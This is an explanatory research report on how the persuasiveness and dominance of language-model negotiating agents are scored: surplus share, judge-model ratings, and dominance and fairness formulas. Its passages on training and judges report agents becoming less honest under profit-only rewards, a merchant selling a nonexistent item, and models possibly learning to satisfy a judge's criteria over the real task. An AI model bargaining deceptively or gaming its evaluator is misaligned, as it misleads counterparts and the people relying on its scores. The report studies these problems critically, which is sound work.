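# Measuring the persuasiveness of language-model negotiating agents

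## Background: what happens in a negotiation between agents and what can be scored

A language-model negotiating agent is a program that bargains for a person or firm by making offers and sending messages written by a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Its counterpart may be another language model, a person, or a simulator that follows fixed rules. Some of this bargaining is already commercial. Liang and Xu (2026) note in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that FishBargain haggles for individual sellers on the Chinese marketplace Xianyu.

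Researchers want to know how well such agents bargain, and in particular how persuasive and dominant they are. They have to infer this from the record of the negotiation.

### How a negotiation runs

Each agent starts from private instructions. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical set, written for an early Google model. The instructions described the seller agent as strategic, aggressive and patient, and told it to get the highest possible price and never accept less than a stated minimum. The buyer agent's instructions mirrored these, with a maximum price instead of a minimum. On every turn, an agent wrote its strategy in parentheses and then its message, and the software deleted the strategy before passing the message on.

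In one sample run, the seller's minimum was $1,000 and the buyer's maximum was $1,100. The seller opened at $2,000 and dropped to $1,500 after the buyer refused. The buyer offered $1,000, then $1,050. The seller could have accepted $1,050 at a small profit but asked for $1,200, reasoning privately that a higher price was possible. They eventually closed a deal. Neither made any arguments, because the format allowed only offers, acceptances, stock rejections and an announcement that the conversation was over.

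Later experiments let the agents talk. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents one command for making an offer and another for sending a message, because in free text it is often unclear whether a price is a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Its negotiations end when one side accepts, when one side quits, or after ten rounds. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), both sides name a price at the same moment in each round, with a message attached, and the deal closes midway between the two prices once the buyer's bid reaches the seller's asking price. In all of these experiments, an utterance is a single message by one party.

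### Prices, limits and surplus

Miceli-Barone and colleagues illustrate the economics with a one-kilogram bag of rice. The buyer could get the same rice on the open market for $2.00, and the seller could sell it there for $1.00. These alternatives are the parties' outside options, or what each gets if the talks fail. They set each side's reservation price, the worst price it would accept, at $2.00 for the buyer and $1.00 for the seller.

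The range between the two reservation prices is the bargaining zone, which researchers call the ZOPA, for "zone of possible agreement". Its width, here $1.00, is the surplus, the total that the two sides gain by trading with each other rather than walking away. Any price inside the zone produces the same surplus, and the price only divides it. At $1.70 the seller gains 70 cents and the buyer 30, so their surplus shares are 70% and 30%. In general, for a price *p*, a seller's reservation price *s* and a buyer's reservation price *b*:

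- seller's surplus share = (*p* − *s*) / (*b* − *s*)
- buyer's surplus share = (*b* − *p*) / (*b* − *s*)

Evaluators prefer the share to the raw price because a small difference in price can be a large part of what the parties have to divide. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) uses a zone from $225,000 to $235,000, where a difference of $1,000 is less than half a percent of the price but a tenth of the zone. Computing the share requires knowing both reservation prices. Experimenters know them because they assign them, but real firms usually keep theirs secret.

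Sometimes there is no zone. If the buyer could get rice elsewhere for 90 cents, no price would suit both sides, so the right result would be no deal. Bergemann and colleagues designed a third of the 600 listings in their tournament without a zone to see whether agents would walk away.

A target price, unlike a minimum price, is one a party hopes for or has been told to aim for. The rice seller might aim for $1.90 and settle for $1.60 without making a mistake, but settling for 95 cents would be a mistake. In early trials, Deng and colleagues found that agents compromised on their minimum price and sometimes treated it as a target, so the researchers had to add repeated warnings that the minimum was absolute.

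Haggling over one price divides a fixed amount. Many real negotiations cover several issues, and then the parties can enlarge the total by trading concessions on issues they value differently. Suppose an early start date is worth $5,000 to an employer and costs a job candidate $1,000 in inconvenience. If the candidate agrees to start early in return for $3,000 more in pay, each side ends up $2,000 better off. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark adapted from business-school exercises, therefore measures both the total pie, which is the sum of both sides' gains over their outside options, and the pie share, which is the fraction one side takes. An agent that takes 60% of a pie worth 70 gains less than one that takes half of a pie worth 100. In a job-offer exercise, 23 pairs of business students reached 87% of the largest possible total on average. Two copies of OpenAI's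 GPT-5 reached 96%, and two copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached only 75%.

### Four things to score

A finished negotiation gives an evaluator four things to score.

- The words. A judge model, which is a language model that rates text written by another party, can score how persuasive an utterance seems. The result is judged persuasiveness.
- The terms of the deal. For a single price, this is usually the surplus share. With several issues, it is the value of the whole package to each side.
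- Whether there was a deal. Over many negotiations this becomes the agreement rate.
- How the counterpart moved. Its successive offers show how much it gave up, and when. Bergemann and colleagues, for instance, compute the fraction of its remaining room that a party concedes per round, and *LLM Rationalis?* counts the turns in which a party repeats its last offer or refuses to concede.

Software can read the terms, the agreement and the sequence of offers straight from the log, but the wording of the messages needs interpretation. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls negotiation "semi-verifiable" because whether the parties agreed is a plain fact, but no automatic check exists for the reasoning and language that led to that result.

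An agent that does well on one of the four measures may also do poorly on another. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where agents run a simulated business and bargain with its suppliers, the agents that win the most surplus per deal also occasionally hold out until the talks collapse. One would expect this trade-off between good terms and frequent agreement, but it doesn't always occur. In the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran among five models, OpenAI's o3 had both the largest surplus share and the highest agreement rate. As a seller, it opened with very high asking prices and then conceded fast enough to close the deal.

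### Why persuasion is hard to isolate

Actual persuasion is the change in a counterpart's belief, offer or decision that the agent's words cause. The main difficulty is showing that the words caused the change. If the rice seller gets $1.90, it may have made a good case for its rice, but it may also have repeated $1.90 until the buyer gave in, met a buyer that gives in to everyone, or bargained under rules that favour sellers.

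An agent can gain a lot through stubborn or well-paced offers, without making any argument. The simulated counterpart that Zhang and colleagues built decides whether to accept based on the offered price, its own urgency, the time left, and how quickly or rigidly the agent has been conceding. Its formula has no term for the quality of an argument, so eloquence can hardly explain why the surplus that models captured from it ranged from 19% for GPT-4o-mini to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. The same study tested three simple rules that concede 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their own limit with each offer. They captured 27%, 29% and 39% of the surplus, all more than GPT-4o-mini.

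A more direct test is to remove the messages and keep the offers. Liang and Xu did this with nine models that negotiated supply contracts against copies of themselves. The agreement rate fell only from 98.9% to 96.4%, and each provider's models still tended to favour buyers or sellers as they had before. Five of the nine models showed no detectable change in how they split the surplus. But the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% for GPT-5-mini and fell for some of Google's models. In those cases the messages did affect the split, but the direction depended on the model.

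Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran a similar test in which one side knew the other's reservation price and the other side knew only a rough range. Across five models, the uninformed side got the better price, contrary to what economic theory predicts. This was largely because it opened with bolder offers, and in about two thirds of trials its first offer was beyond what the counterpart could accept. When the researchers suppressed the messages for GPT-5.2, uninformed buyers lost about half of their advantage, while uninformed sellers kept nearly all of theirs. An evaluator who saw only the prices might have credited these agents with skilful persuasion, although a good part of their success came from not knowing exactly what the counterpart could accept.

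The counterpart and the role matter as much. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament in which the seller always posts the first price. Against the same five opponents, o3 took an average of 47% of the surplus as a buyer and 77% as a seller. As a seller, it took 88% against Gemini 2.5 Flash but 68% against a copy of itself. Instructions can matter more than either. Liang and Xu told each agent how much it would lose from delay, and buyers took an average of 71% of the surplus when they were the patient side and 40% when the seller was. Among the factors their design varied, these patience settings explained 90% of the variation in the split.

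A good price is weak evidence of persuasion unless the evaluator compares negotiations that differ in little besides their wording. The counterpart, roles, limits and sequence of offers all have to stay the same. The sequence of offers is hard to keep the same because an agent that talks differently will usually bid differently too.

### Reliability and validity

A measure's reliability is how consistently it gives the same result when repeated. Its validity is how well it measures what people claim it measures, and a highly reliable measure can still have little validity.

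For example, anyone who recalculates surplus share from the same log gets the same number. A new negotiation over another item gives a different number, so a reliable average takes many runs. Zhang and colleagues put each model through 1,800 negotiations, which was enough to estimate its average share to within about 1.5 points. Validity depends on how a score is used, so surplus share is valid almost by definition as a measure of money gained but much less valid as a measure of persuasion, for all the reasons above.

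Ratings of text can be reliable in how they rank agents but not in the absolute scores they give. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had two judge models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM 5.2, rate the honesty of agents from 0 to 4. The judges put 16 experiments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.979, where 1 means an identical order. Their absolute scores differed, partly because they drew the line between an outright lie and a misleading truth in different places. A claim that one group of agents was less honest than another would therefore hold under either judge, but an absolute honesty score such as 1.1 would depend on which judge gave it. Agreement between the judges supports the reliability of their ratings but doesn't establish validity, because both could make the same errors.

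### What depends on the scores

Developers use these scores both to rank agents and to train them, so flaws in a score can become flaws in the agent. Bergemann and colleagues first trained small open models on example negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning then brought the number of deals back up but reversed some of the surplus gains. The researchers attribute this result to the design of the reward.

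Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model with a reward for profit alone, which did not include honesty. The model got better prices, but its rated honesty fell, by as much as 0.72 points on the five-level scale when it was trained as a seller. One version of the trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's reservation price, so the buyer lost money on average by trading.

Buyers choosing among these systems face the same problem. In Liang and Xu's tests, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group accepted none. A plain agreement rate counts all of those contracts as successes. Anthropic let Claude agents trade books for its employees in *Project Swap* (2026), and is now looking at how agents should behave when they bargain for people. 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news article,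 relays a Financial Times report that the company has asked law firms how lawyers serve a client while reaching a fair result. Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of the other side's agent.

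## How a judge model scores an utterance

Evaluators usually score the words of a negotiation by giving them to a judge model with a description of the quality to rate. The judge model doesn't need a reference text, unlike older automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which counts how many words a text shares with a reference that a person wrote. Those metrics are of little use here because a seller can answer "that's too expensive" in many good ways, so there is no reference text to compare with.

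G-Eval is a widely used way of writing those instructions. Liu, Iter and colleagues developed it for summaries and chat replies (*G-EVAL*, 2023), and other researchers have since applied it to bargaining.

### G-Eval step by step

The evaluator starts by writing a task description and a criterion. To measure the coherence of summaries, Liu and colleagues told the judge to rate one summary of a news article on one metric. They defined coherence as "the collective quality of all sentences", added a few lines about good structure, and set a scale from 1 to 5.

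Next, the evaluator adds the line "Evaluation Steps:" and the model continues by writing its own detailed instructions. For coherence, the model produced three steps: read the article and find its main points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score from 1 to 5.

The judge then receives the description, the criterion, the steps, the article and the summary in a single prompt. The prompt ends with a form missing only the score, and the judge fills in a number.

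The last step turns this number into a finer score. Liu and colleagues had noticed that judges return whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so many texts end up tied. On some tasks the judge also gives nearly everything the same digit, such as a 3. But before a language model writes a digit, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, including each digit from 1 to 5. G-Eval uses those probabilities to compute the expected rating:

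score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

Suppose the judge gives a message a 10% chance of a 3, a 65% chance of a 4 and a 25% chance of a 5. The score is 0.3 + 2.6 + 1.25 = 4.15. If the chances for another message are 30%, 60% and 10%, its score is 3.8. If the judge's most likely digit were used instead, both messages would score 4.

Liu and colleagues could not see GPT-4's probabilities when they ran their tests, so they asked for each rating 20 times, with the model set to pick words at random according to those probabilities. They used the frequencies of the ratings as estimates. If 2 of the 20 answers are 3, 13 are 4 and 5 are 5, the estimates are 10%, 65% and 25%, the same as the first message's probabilities. The resulting score is the average of the 20 ratings. More samples bring this average closer to the judge's expected rating, but they don't correct the judge's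 errors about the text.

The researchers checked the judge's ratings against human ratings. On a benchmark of news summaries, GPT-4's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with the human ones, compared with 0.474 for the best earlier method. This is a moderate correlation, meaning that the judge and the people put about seven out of ten pairs of summaries in the same order. On chat replies, the correlation was 0.588.

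Most of the performance comes from GPT-4 rather than the procedure around it. When the researchers left out the task description, the criterion and the steps and just asked for a score from 1 to 5, the correlation on summaries fell only to 0.479. It was 0.500 without the generated steps and 0.502 without the probability weighting.

In these tests, human raters scored summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and chat replies for qualities such as naturalness and engagingness, but they did not score persuasiveness. A careful reader can assess most of these qualities from the text alone. Persuasiveness is harder to assess because it depends on the text's effect on a particular listener, and the judge model has only the text.

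Suppose the rice seller asks for $1.80 in two ways. One message states only the price. The other adds that the rice is from this year's harvest, that only three bags are left, and that the restaurant next door buys it every week. A judge will very likely rate the second message more persuasive, but a buyer who has another offer at $1.75 may well turn down both.

### The merchant study

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Active Merchant Non-player Characters*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) used G-Eval to rate video-game shopkeepers that haggle. Merchants in such games normally sell at fixed prices and speak from a script. The researchers' system, MART, estimates what an item is worth and then bargains over its price.

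The dataset contained 3,270 items with known prices from World of Warcraft Classic, with 327 set aside for testing. The merchant knew the item's description and retail price. GPT-4o played the customer, who wanted a discount of 10% to 25%. The customer opened by naming the item it wanted, and the two sides bargained until the customer decided whether to buy.

The researchers tested five merchants, all based on Meta's Llama 3 models. Three of them, with 1 billion, 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (1b, 8b and 405b), received instructions but no special training. The instructions listed ten tactics. Six come from research on persuasion: liking, reciprocity, social proof, consistency, authority and scarcity. The other four appeal to what a player gets from an item: enjoyment, a stronger character, a striking appearance and value for money.

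The researchers trained the remaining two merchants, a 1b and an 8b model, to imitate a larger model, a process called distillation. They generated the training dialogues by having the 405b model play the merchant in 2,943 negotiations over items outside the test set, again with GPT-4o as the customer. They told the 405b model to choose a suitable tactic before writing each utterance, so that the smaller models would learn to be persuasive from its example.

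Following G-Eval, GPT-4 rated each of the 7,521 merchant utterances 20 times on a five-point scale, for a total of about 150,000 ratings. The researchers also recorded the agreement rate and a measure they call dominance, which is 0 if the deal closed at the customer's desired price and 1 if it closed at the full retail price. The last column below, which multiplies dominance by the agreement rate, is not from the study.

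| Merchant | Judged persuasiveness (1–5) | Dominance | Agreement rate | Dominance × agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted 1b | 2.95 | 0.14 | 90.52% | 0.13 |
| Prompted 8b | 3.74 | 0.42 | 96.94% | 0.41 |
| Prompted 405b | 3.92 | 0.47 | 90.83% | 0.43 |
| Distilled 1b | 3.65 | 0.26 | 82.57% | 0.21 |
| Distilled 8b | 3.99 | 0.40 | 81.04% | 0.32 |

These models date from 2024, so their absolute scores are weak evidence about current agents. Absolute scores also depend heavily on the software around a model. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the bargaining task from MultiAgentBench, a test suite for groups of agents. They replaced the original prompts and tools with a common set but kept the original success criteria. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 72.1 to 38.4 and GPT-4o-mini from 74.5 to 57.7, so the gap between them grew from about 2 points to about 19. The pattern across the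 merchant study's columns is still useful, since all five merchants faced the same customer and judge.

### How the ratings compare with the results

The distilled 8b merchant has the highest persuasiveness score in the table and the lowest agreement rate. It failed to make a sale in 62 of its 327 negotiations. The prompted 8b merchant, which the judge rated a quarter of a point lower, failed in 10.

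Across the five merchants, persuasiveness has a rank correlation of −0.2 with agreement and 0.7 with dominance. Five models are too few to conclude that persuasive merchants get better prices but fewer deals. If persuasiveness and dominance were unrelated, there would still be a 12% chance of a correlation of 0.7 or more, since 14 of the 120 possible orderings of five models give one. The correlation with agreement is even less reliable, changing from −0.2 to 0.6 when the distilled 8b merchant is excluded.

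Dominance covers only the negotiations that ended in a deal, so it overrates a merchant that loses many sales. Multiplying it by the agreement rate gives the average over all 327 negotiations, with each failure counted as zero. By this measure, the prompted 405b merchant comes first with 0.43, the prompted 8b second with 0.41, and the distilled 8b only third with 0.32. Counting a lost sale as zero is fair if the item would otherwise go unsold, but too low if another customer will soon come along.

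A developer who chose a merchant by its persuasiveness score would pick the distilled 8b. Kim and colleagues recommend this model, partly because it is much smaller than the 405b and partly because they take a high persuasiveness score as a sign that a merchant is well equipped for its job. But on the combined measure, the distilled model does about 20% worse than the prompted 8b, which is the same size.

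The prompted 8b has slightly higher dominance than the distilled 8b, at 0.42 against 0.40, and the two differ mainly in how often they close a deal. These figures don't support the researchers' further suggestion that developers use the distilled 8b for a stubborn, high-dominance merchant and the prompted 8b for an accommodating, low-dominance one.

Comparing each distilled merchant with the prompted merchant of the same size is more informative. At both sizes, the distilled merchant has a higher persuasiveness score (by 0.70 points for the 1b and 0.25 for the 8b) but a lower agreement rate (by 8 and 16 percentage points). For the 1b, better prices more than make up for the lost sales, so the combined measure is higher (0.21 against 0.13). For the 8b, prices are no better, and the combined measure is lower despite the higher persuasiveness score.

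### Why the distilled merchants may score so well

One likely reason is that Kim and colleagues asked the judge to score how effectively a merchant used the ten tactics to make persuasive statements. A message that warns of low stock and compliments the customer's taste contains two recognisable tactics. A message that only takes 5% off the price contains one at most, even though it may close the sale.

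The distilled merchants were trained on dialogues in which the 405b model had chosen a tactic before each utterance, so they learned to use the tactics that the judge scored. The prompted merchants had the list of tactics in their instructions but no such training.

Liu and colleagues had warned of a similar problem. If developers reward a model for high scores from a judge, they wrote, the model may learn to satisfy the judge's criteria instead of the task's real criteria. Kim and colleagues did not use ratings as a reward, but they drew on the same list of tactics for the training dialogues and the evaluation, which could have much the same effect.

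This explanation fits the numbers, but the study doesn't prove it. It also explains the high ratings better than the lost sales. In the training dialogues, the merchant kept pressing the customer until the customer decided, and the distilled models may have copied this persistence. The researchers also compressed the models so that training needed fewer resources, which may have made them worse at bargaining. The distilled merchants produced about 4.2 utterances per negotiation, compared with about 5 for prompted merchants of the same sizes. This may be a small sign that customers walked away from the distilled merchants sooner, although quick acceptances would also shorten the talks.

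The explanation is fairly easy to test. A judge could rate the same 7,521 utterances under a criterion that doesn't mention tactics, such as how likely the customer is to raise its offer after reading the message. If the distilled 8b then lost its lead, the list of tactics would probably explain the lead. A researcher could also count the tactics in each utterance and check how much of the variation in ratings the count explains.

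Other lines in the transcripts may sound persuasive but are bad business. The 405b merchant tried to rescue a sale by offering a free upgrade to a premium pouch. This is a textbook use of reciprocity, but games don't usually provide for such gifts, and none of the three measures subtracts their cost. The prompted 1b merchant sold a customer a cloak that doesn't exist in the game. It also offered a "15% discount" on 1,569 gold but quoted 1,455 instead of 1,333.65. A judge can catch mistakes like these only if its prompt includes the stock list and it checks the arithmetic.

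### Other ways to ask a judge

Rating utterances one at a time has the advantage that the judge doesn't need to see the counterpart's response, so the score can reflect the words alone. Other formats show the judge more of the negotiation, and its outcome tends to influence the score.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate entire conversations in which one model tried to talk another into something harmful, such as buying a dubious financial plan. Each point on the 1-to-5 scale describes both the arguments and the listener's response. A 1 means the arguments are unconvincing and the listener firmly rejects the request, while a 5 means the arguments are highly compelling and the listener accepts with enthusiasm.

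The scale works as long as good arguments succeed and bad ones fail. It has no obvious score for an excellent argument that a stubborn listener rejects, or for a feeble one that a gullible listener accepts. In those cases the score depends on which half of the description the judge weights more heavily, and a reader who sees only the number can't tell which half that was.

The scores varied a lot with the listener's personality, as a measure of actual persuasion should. GPT-4o averaged 4.08 with emotionally sensitive listeners and 2.76 with resilient ones. Llama-3.1-8B's averages ranged from 3.77 with anxious listeners to 1.93 with resilient ones.

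Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge, was also one of the four persuaders, and it gave itself the highest average rating, 3.78 against 3.67 for GPT-4o. Human reviewers confirmed 92.6% of the judge's assessments when it identified unethical tactics, a separate task, but that check doesn't show how accurate its effectiveness ratings are. The listener in each conversation also had to mark every request as accepted or rejected, so the researchers could have counted acceptances directly and asked the judge to assess only the arguments.

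A judge can rate the buyer and the seller separately for the same dialogue. This lets researchers compare sellers with sellers and buyers with buyers, which matters because results depend heavily on the role.

Two ratings also allow a check, which a single rating doesn't, of whether the judge is basing its ratings on the price. If the parties haggled over a single price and the judge gives both a 4, its ratings must reflect something besides how the money was divided. That can be reasonable, since two skilled bargainers may meet in the middle. But if the seller's rating minus the buyer's rises steadily with the price over many dialogues, the judge is probably basing its ratings on the price.

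A judge can also decide from the listener's replies whether the listener was convinced. For example, in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi gave two copies of a model unequal roles, such as school principal and teacher, and had one try to change the other's mind. GPT-5 then labelled the conversation "persuaded" or "not persuaded".

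Success rates ranged from 15.7% to 30.9%, and all six models were more successful when the persuader had the higher status. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the rate was 25.0% for low-status persuaders and 30.9% for high-status ones. Both conditions began with the same opening arguments, so a judge that rated only those arguments would not have detected the difference.

Vijjini and colleagues also compared the judge with three human annotators and found agreement in 83% of cases. High agreement is easy to reach here because most conversations end without persuasion. Someone who always answered "not persuaded" would match the judge's label in 69% to 84% of conversations, depending on the model and the roles. The researchers therefore also report a kappa of 0.64, which is respectable. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

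The measured success rate also depends somewhat on the turn at which the judge scores the conversation. For high-status persuaders running on Qwen, it was 30.9% at the fifth turn and 28.5% at the fifteenth.

Of these formats, this one comes closest to measuring actual persuasion, but it suits debates better than price negotiations. A listener in a debate has little reason to hide a change of mind, whereas a buyer who has come to believe that the rice is worth $1.90 would weaken their position by admitting it. Buyers may also say they are impressed just to be polite, and then offer the same price as before.

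**Pairwise preference.** Finally, a judge can read two dialogues and choose the better one. The evaluator doesn't have to define what separates a 3 from a 4, and the judge can't give every dialogue the same score. But a preference doesn't measure how much better the chosen dialogue is. A buyer that saves one dollar more than its rival gets the same win as one that saves a hundred dollars more. As with the other formats, the result depends heavily on what the evaluator tells the judge to consider.

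### When the judge is told to weigh the outcome

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, used pairwise preference to check another measure of their own. That measure, MERIT, scores a buyer on three things. The first is the buyer's surplus share. The second is how far the buyer moved the price from the seller's opening price toward the seller's cost, as a fraction of that distance. The third is how similar the item it bought is to the item it wanted, with 1 for the item itself:

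MERIT = 1.01 × surplus share + 0.88 × price movement + 1.10 × similarity

The weights are those that best fit the answers to a survey of 180 people, who each saw 20 pairs of negotiations and said which one in each pair was better for the buyer. The formula predicted people's choices better than profit alone did, scoring 0.80 against 0.68 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

They next put the formula into the buyer's instructions as a private reward to maximise. They compared this coached buyer with ReAct, which reasons before it acts, and OG-Narrator, which raises its offers on a fixed schedule from 50% to 100% of its budget. The coached buyer had the highest average MERIT score of the three, as one might expect, since it knew the formula.

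The judge, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, read pairs of dialogues in random order and chose the one more favourable to the buyer, "considering outcome, budget adherence, features". It preferred the coached buyer to OG-Narrator about 85% of the time on average, and to ReAct roughly 70% to 83% of the time. Oh and colleagues describe this as an independent evaluation that corroborates their main findings.

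The judge and the MERIT formula agree only because both depend on the price, so the judge is not an independent check on the formula. In one example, a camera has an opening price of $550, the buyer's budget is $500 and the seller's cost is $400. If the buyer gets the camera it wanted for $450, its surplus share is 0.50, its price movement is 0.67 and its MERIT score is 2.20. At $430, the score is 2.52. For a given item with given limits, a lower price always means a higher score. A judge that sees both dialogues and is told to consider the outcome and the budget will most likely also choose the one that ended at $430.

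Failed negotiations have a similar effect. MERIT counts them as zero, and a judge that considers the outcome will usually prefer a reasonable deal to no deal. In the tests against a Gemini 1.5 Pro seller, OG-Narrator closed 42.6% of single-item negotiations on average across five buyer models, and the coached buyers closed 99.2%. If the judge's pairs included failed negotiations, many of its choices would have been easy and had little to do with how anyone bargained.

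The two measures also overlap in other ways. The judge's question is a shortened version of the survey that produced the weights, so the formula and the judge use the same idea of a good negotiation. The sample prompt also includes the seller's private thoughts, including that the seller would take anything above $400. With that information, a judge can work out how good the price was almost as precisely as the formula can.

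The judge's preferences still suggest that the formula doesn't lead buyers into deals that look absurd to a reader, such as a bargain price for something the buyer has no use for. Oh and colleagues also conclude that the coached buyer's strategies are sounder, but a judge that sees the result can't establish that. The same problem would arise if someone used the whole-dialogue scale described earlier to show that persuasive models win more acceptances. Acceptance is part of the definition of a high score, so some correlation is guaranteed.

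Independent evidence would require a judge that can't use the outcome. An evaluator could remove the prices and closing messages and ask only about the arguments, although the tone of the remaining messages might still reveal the result. A simpler approach is to compare only dialogues about the same item that closed at the same price. Both negotiations in the sample prompt end at $450, so price can't explain a preference between them. If the coached buyer still won most such pairs, the judge would be responding to more than the price. If it won about half, the earlier preference was probably just for lower prices.

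## Two meanings of dominance: a share of the price range and a manner of speaking

"Dominance" has two meanings in research on negotiating agents. Some researchers use it to mean that the agreed price is close to the agent's preferred end of a price range. Others use it to mean that the agent behaves assertively and forcefully, whatever price it gets. "Price dominance" and "dominant manner" are clearer names, since an agent can have either without the other.

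### Price dominance

The merchant study measured price dominance. For each sale, Kim and colleagues computed

dominance = (agreed price − player's target price) / (retail price − player's target price)

and then averaged the results over the negotiations that ended in a sale.

Suppose an item has a retail price of 1,000 and the merchant sells it for 900. If the player hoped to pay 850, dominance is 50/150, or 0.33. If the player hoped to pay 750, it is 150/250, or 0.60. The merchant earns the same amount either way. If the player aimed for 900, the same sale would score 0.

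The score therefore depends on the player's target price as well as the merchant's bargaining. This matters little when all the merchants face players with similar targets, but it matters a lot when comparing studies whose players have different ones. A merchant whose players want 40% off will look more dominant than one whose players want 10% off, even if both sell at the same prices.

Surplus share uses the parties' reservation prices instead of their target prices. If the seller would accept 600 and the buyer would pay up to 950, a price of 900 gives the seller a share of 300/350, or 0.86, whatever the buyer's target. This can give a very different impression of the deal. A buyer who aimed for 850 got two thirds of the discount it wanted but still paid close to its limit. Kim and colleagues report target prices but no reservation prices, so nobody can compute surplus shares for their merchants.

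Chatterjee, Miller and Parepally (2024), in *AgreeMate*, had Llama models haggle over Craigslist listings. They scored the deals with two other formulas that use target prices:

- fairness = 1 − 2 × |price − midpoint of the two targets| / (seller's target − buyer's target)
- bias = 2 × |seller's target − price| / (seller's target − buyer's target) − 1

A fairness of 1 means the price is halfway between the targets. A bias of −1 means the seller got its target price, and +1 means the buyer did. As printed, the fairness formula divides by the seller's target minus itself, which is zero. This is presumably a misprint, so the version above divides by the gap between the two targets, as the bias formula does.

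Here is the same sale at 900 under all four measures, with the retail price as the seller's target.

| Measure | Buyer's target is 850 | Buyer's target is 750 |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Bias | +0.33 (favours the buyer) | −0.20 (favours the seller) |
| Seller's surplus share | 0.86 | 0.86 |

For any price between the two targets, bias equals 1 − 2 × dominance, and fairness equals 1 minus the absolute value of the bias. The three scores therefore carry the same information, except that fairness doesn't show which side did better.

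The fairness score is highest when both sides fall equally short of their targets, which doesn't necessarily mean that they split the surplus evenly. With targets of 750 and 1,000, fairness is highest at a price of 875, where the seller takes 79% of the surplus. A price of 775 would split the surplus evenly, but its fairness is only 0.20.

### Scores below 0 and above 1

These formulas don't require the price to fall between the two targets. If the buyer aims for 750, dominance is −0.2 at a sale price of 700 and 1.2 at 1,050.

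Surplus share can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but only when one side accepts a deal that is worse for it than no deal. A dominance score outside that range may not reflect a mistake, because a seller that would accept 600 still gains 100 by selling at 700, even if that price puts the score outside the range.

Dominance scores become unstable when the player's target is close to the retail price, because the formula divides by the gap between them. If the player wants 25% off an item priced at 1,000, a change of 10 in the agreed price changes dominance by 0.04. If the player wants 10% off, the same change in price changes it by 0.10. A sale at 750 scores 0 in the first case and −1.5 in the second.

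This seems to have affected at least one merchant in the study. The prompted 1b merchant had an average dominance of 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.54. If every score lay between 0 and 1, the standard deviation could be at most √(0.14 × 0.86), or about 0.35, so some of its sales must have closed below the player's target or above the retail price. The other four merchants' standard deviations, 0.17 to 0.26, are no evidence of such sales.

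Cheap items make the problem worse. Items in the dataset cost as little as 10 coppers, and a copper is the game's smallest coin. If a player wants 10% off a 10-copper item, the target is one copper below the retail price, so any sale in that range must score exactly 0 or 1.

One remedy is to add up the merchant's gains over all sales and divide by the sum of the gaps. For example, two items both cost 1,000. The first player wants to pay 900 and gets the item for 850, so dominance is −0.5. The second wants to pay 750 and pays 900, so dominance is 0.6. The two scores average 0.05, which suggests that the merchant got almost nothing. The pooled score is (−50 + 150) / (100 + 250), or 0.29. But pooling gives expensive items more weight, so a researcher who wants every item to count equally might prefer the median.

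Chatterjee and colleagues describe fairness as ranging from 0 to 1, yet they report averages of −0.35 for aggressive buyers with fair sellers and −0.50 for passive buyers with passive sellers. If they used the formula above, an average of −0.50 means that prices were, on average, three quarters of the gap away from the midpoint, well past one of the targets.

Their bias formula also has a problem with such prices, because it does not distinguish a price above the seller's target from one equally far below it. In the example with a buyer's target of 750, sales at 950 and 1,050 both score −0.6, although the seller earns 100 more at 1,050. Removing the absolute value would fix this.

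### Dominant manner and the MIT competition

Psychologists often use a scheme called the interpersonal circumplex to describe how people treat each other on two scales, warmth and dominance. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes using this scheme to design negotiating agents, partly because researchers can measure the two scales separately. A firm but friendly negotiator is high on both.

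Most of the evidence on how these qualities affect agents' results comes from an MIT competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025). Across two rounds, 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers told the model to forget anything it knew about negotiation and follow the entrant's advice, so that differences between agents would come from the instructions.

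In the preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. In the final round, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. In every exercise, each agent met every other agent twice, once in each role. That makes 64,262 negotiations in the preliminary round and 115,836 in the final, or 180,098 in total.

PNAS published a later version of the study in June 2026. MIT Sloan's press release on that version, *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), gives the total as over 180,000, with entrants from over 40 countries. The 2025 manuscript gives more than 50 countries, and its abstract mentions only "over 120,000", roughly the size of the final round. The main finding about warmth is the same. The detailed figures below are from the 2025 manuscript.

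#### How the researchers rated the agents

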